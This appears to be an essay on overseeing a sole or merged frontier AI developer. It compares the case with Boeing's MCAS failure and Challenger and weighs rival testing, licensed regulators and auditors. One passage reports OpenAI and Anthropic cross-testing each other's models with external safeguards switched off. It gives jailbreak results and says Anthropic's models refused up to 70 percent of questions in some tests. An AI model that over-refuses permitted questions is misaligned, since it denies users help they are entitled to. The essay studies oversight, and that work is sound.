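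After Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, Harry Stonecipher's financial methods spread partly because investors liked them. Merging AI developers would also have to choose whose rules to follow on how long to test a model, who could block its release and which uses to refuse. If they chose the strictest rules, the merger could make every part of the new organisation safer. But the project's sponsor would have a large say in that choice, as investors did at Boeing.

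The dispute over military uses suggests what the American government might prefer. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using them for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. When they could not agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American business. It could do this because other developers were available.

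A government that reacted this way would probably not choose Anthropic's rules for a joint project. Refusing certain uses is different from testing carefully, so the dispute only partly indicates how such a project would treat safety. But while developers remain separate, one that adopts bad habits does not impose them on the others.

### What rivals contribute to oversight

Competitors can also find each other's mistakes. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Both companies switched off some safeguards outside the models so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

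OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions in tests of whether models make things up. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. Anthropic's models were generally less resistant to jailbreaks than those two. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models. Anthropic was more critical of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially over misuse.

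The exchange was useful partly because the companies had thought of different tests. OpenAI wrote that some of Anthropic's tests covered unusual situations outside OpenAI's own priorities, such as whistleblowing. A developer working alone can easily miss an important test, as Boeing did when it never simulated the strongest movement MCAS could command.

The results are less reliable as a ranking. OpenAI wrote some of its tests to exploit weaknesses in its own models, and it warned against sweeping conclusions. Both companies also took part voluntarily, and Vipra and Korinek had warned two years earlier that developers might agree to go easy on one another. The published criticisms suggest this did not happen in 2025, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

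A joint project could set up separate teams to test each other's models, and government institutes could run similar tests. But the teams would report to the same senior managers, who could overrule them when a result threatened the schedule.

Rivals also give employees somewhere else to go. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI follow human intentions, resigned in May 2024, saying that the company was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. He soon joined Anthropic. Barkett and colleagues list him with Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders among the researchers who left frontier developers and publicly explained why. If only one organisation built frontier AI, researchers who resigned would have to give up that work, so more of them might stay and keep quiet. But when researchers leave, the developer loses the people most likely to object, and their objections would have had the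 most effect from inside.

### Independent regulators

The FAA relied on Boeing's employees because it had too few experts of its own. The overseer of a joint AI project would probably have the same problem. Barkett and colleagues argue that people learn to evaluate frontier AI mainly by building it, so outside bodies fall further behind each year.

Clark and Hadfield treat the MAX as a failure of self-regulation and propose moving safety checks outside the company. The government would decide what regulation must achieve and license private regulators to achieve it. Each company would have to hire one, and the government could revoke the licence of any regulator that failed. They imagine aircraft manufacturers turning their safety staff into a separate company, whose goal would be to guarantee that new aircraft are safe and that typical pilots can learn to fly them within a day. Such a company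 would have had good reason to study MCAS and test it on pilots.

It would also have had to learn that Boeing had strengthened the software in 2016, and it would have depended on Boeing's fees. Clark and Hadfield recognise the danger of depending on such fees from the history of credit-rating agencies, which take fees from the organisations whose debt they rate. They cite evidence that one agency, S&P, recovered from damage to its reputation by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

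They also insist that the government supervise the regulators properly. The FAA had not properly supervised Boeing's representatives or other manufacturers' staff. In 2015 government investigators found that one inspector responsible for nearly 400 people had reviewed the work of only nine in a year.

A sole developer would make the scheme harder to run. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), a later version of the proposal, says that an industry must be large enough to support several regulators and that companies must be able to switch between them. With one developer, all the regulators would compete for a single customer, and the easiest way to win it might be to promise leniency. The government would do better to choose the regulator itself and pay it from a levy on the developer. Clark worked at OpenAI when he wrote the first version and at Anthropic by the later one, so he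 had a professional interest in how governments regulate AI developers.

### Auditors and normalised deviance

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine a developer's whole organisation, including models that only its staff use and how managers make safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. They recommend that the leading developers soon adopt the second, in which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception at the highest level, but the top two levels are not yet feasible, so nobody could give the strongest assurance about a joint project that started now.

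One of their proposals applies closely to the MAX. Auditors would state their assumptions, and their conclusions would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. Under that rule, Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS would have expired when the company made the software more powerful, and somebody would have had to redo the analysis.

Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. This would matter more with a sole developer, because an auditor who hoped to build frontier AI would have only one possible employer to please.

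Barkett and colleagues doubt that extra procedures are enough, because an organisation can follow all its procedures and still gradually accept more risk. They want safety staff to report to someone who is not responsible for the release date, and managers to answer objections in writing. They also want fresh evidence that each new model is safe, however well the previous ones behaved. Written answers from senior managers might have helped at Boeing, where doubts about MCAS apparently never reached the chief project engineer.

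The evidence that AI developers are drifting in this way is thin so far. Barkett and colleagues admit that researchers' resignations and changes to safety policies could also occur in organisations that are learning. They suggest checking whether developers change their policies after new safety findings or after competitors' moves. With a sole developer, one could instead check whether its policies loosened as deadlines approached.

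The table combines some of these authors' proposals with others that follow from Boeing's history.

| Problem | Safeguard for a sole developer | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Customers cannot leave | Rules on quality and access like those for public utilities | Customers may not notice harm to other people |
| The government cannot do without the project | An older, well-tested model kept ready as a replacement | The older model may share the flaw |
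| The overseer relies on the project's staff | Auditors with full access, paid from a levy | Few experts outside the project |
| Bad habits spread in the merger | The strictest existing rule in each area, and safety staff who can block a release | Managers may appoint people who rarely object |
| No rival models or tests | Separate internal teams and government testers | The teams share the same senior managers |

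The replacement model is probably the most important of these, because without it the government may feel unable to act on a danger that the others reveal. It would also be expensive, since the project would have to keep computing power and staff available for a model that most customers no longer wanted.

### A publicly owned project

Public ownership would remove share-price bonuses and the pressure to buy back shares, but neither explains much about MCAS. A publicly owned project would still have deadlines, and its customers would still have no alternative.

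The space shuttle Challenger, one of the cases that Barkett and colleagues examine, belonged to NASA, a public agency with no shareholders. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, warned NASA that cold weather could make the booster seals fail. The launch had been delayed several times, and earlier flights had returned safely with damaged seals. By then the engineers had to prove that a launch would be dangerous, even though NASA should have required proof that it was safe. NASA launched the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

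Public ownership could make it harder to stop a project. A government could halt its own AI programme without an export-control letter, but its officials would have to admit that a project they had promoted and paid for was unsafe. ITIF attributes part of Airbus's improvement over 25 years to its governments' gradual withdrawal from company decisions. That evidence concerns business results more than safety, but it suggests that political owners put their own pressures on a company.

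Shared international ownership might help. Clark and Hadfield describe a scheme in which five countries accept the same private audits of medical devices, and argue that an auditor who gained undue influence over one government would be unlikely to gain it over all five. The same could be true of an AI project if each country's inspectors had full access and could order a stop without the others' consent. Governments that had joined to build AI quickly might be reluctant to give one another that power.
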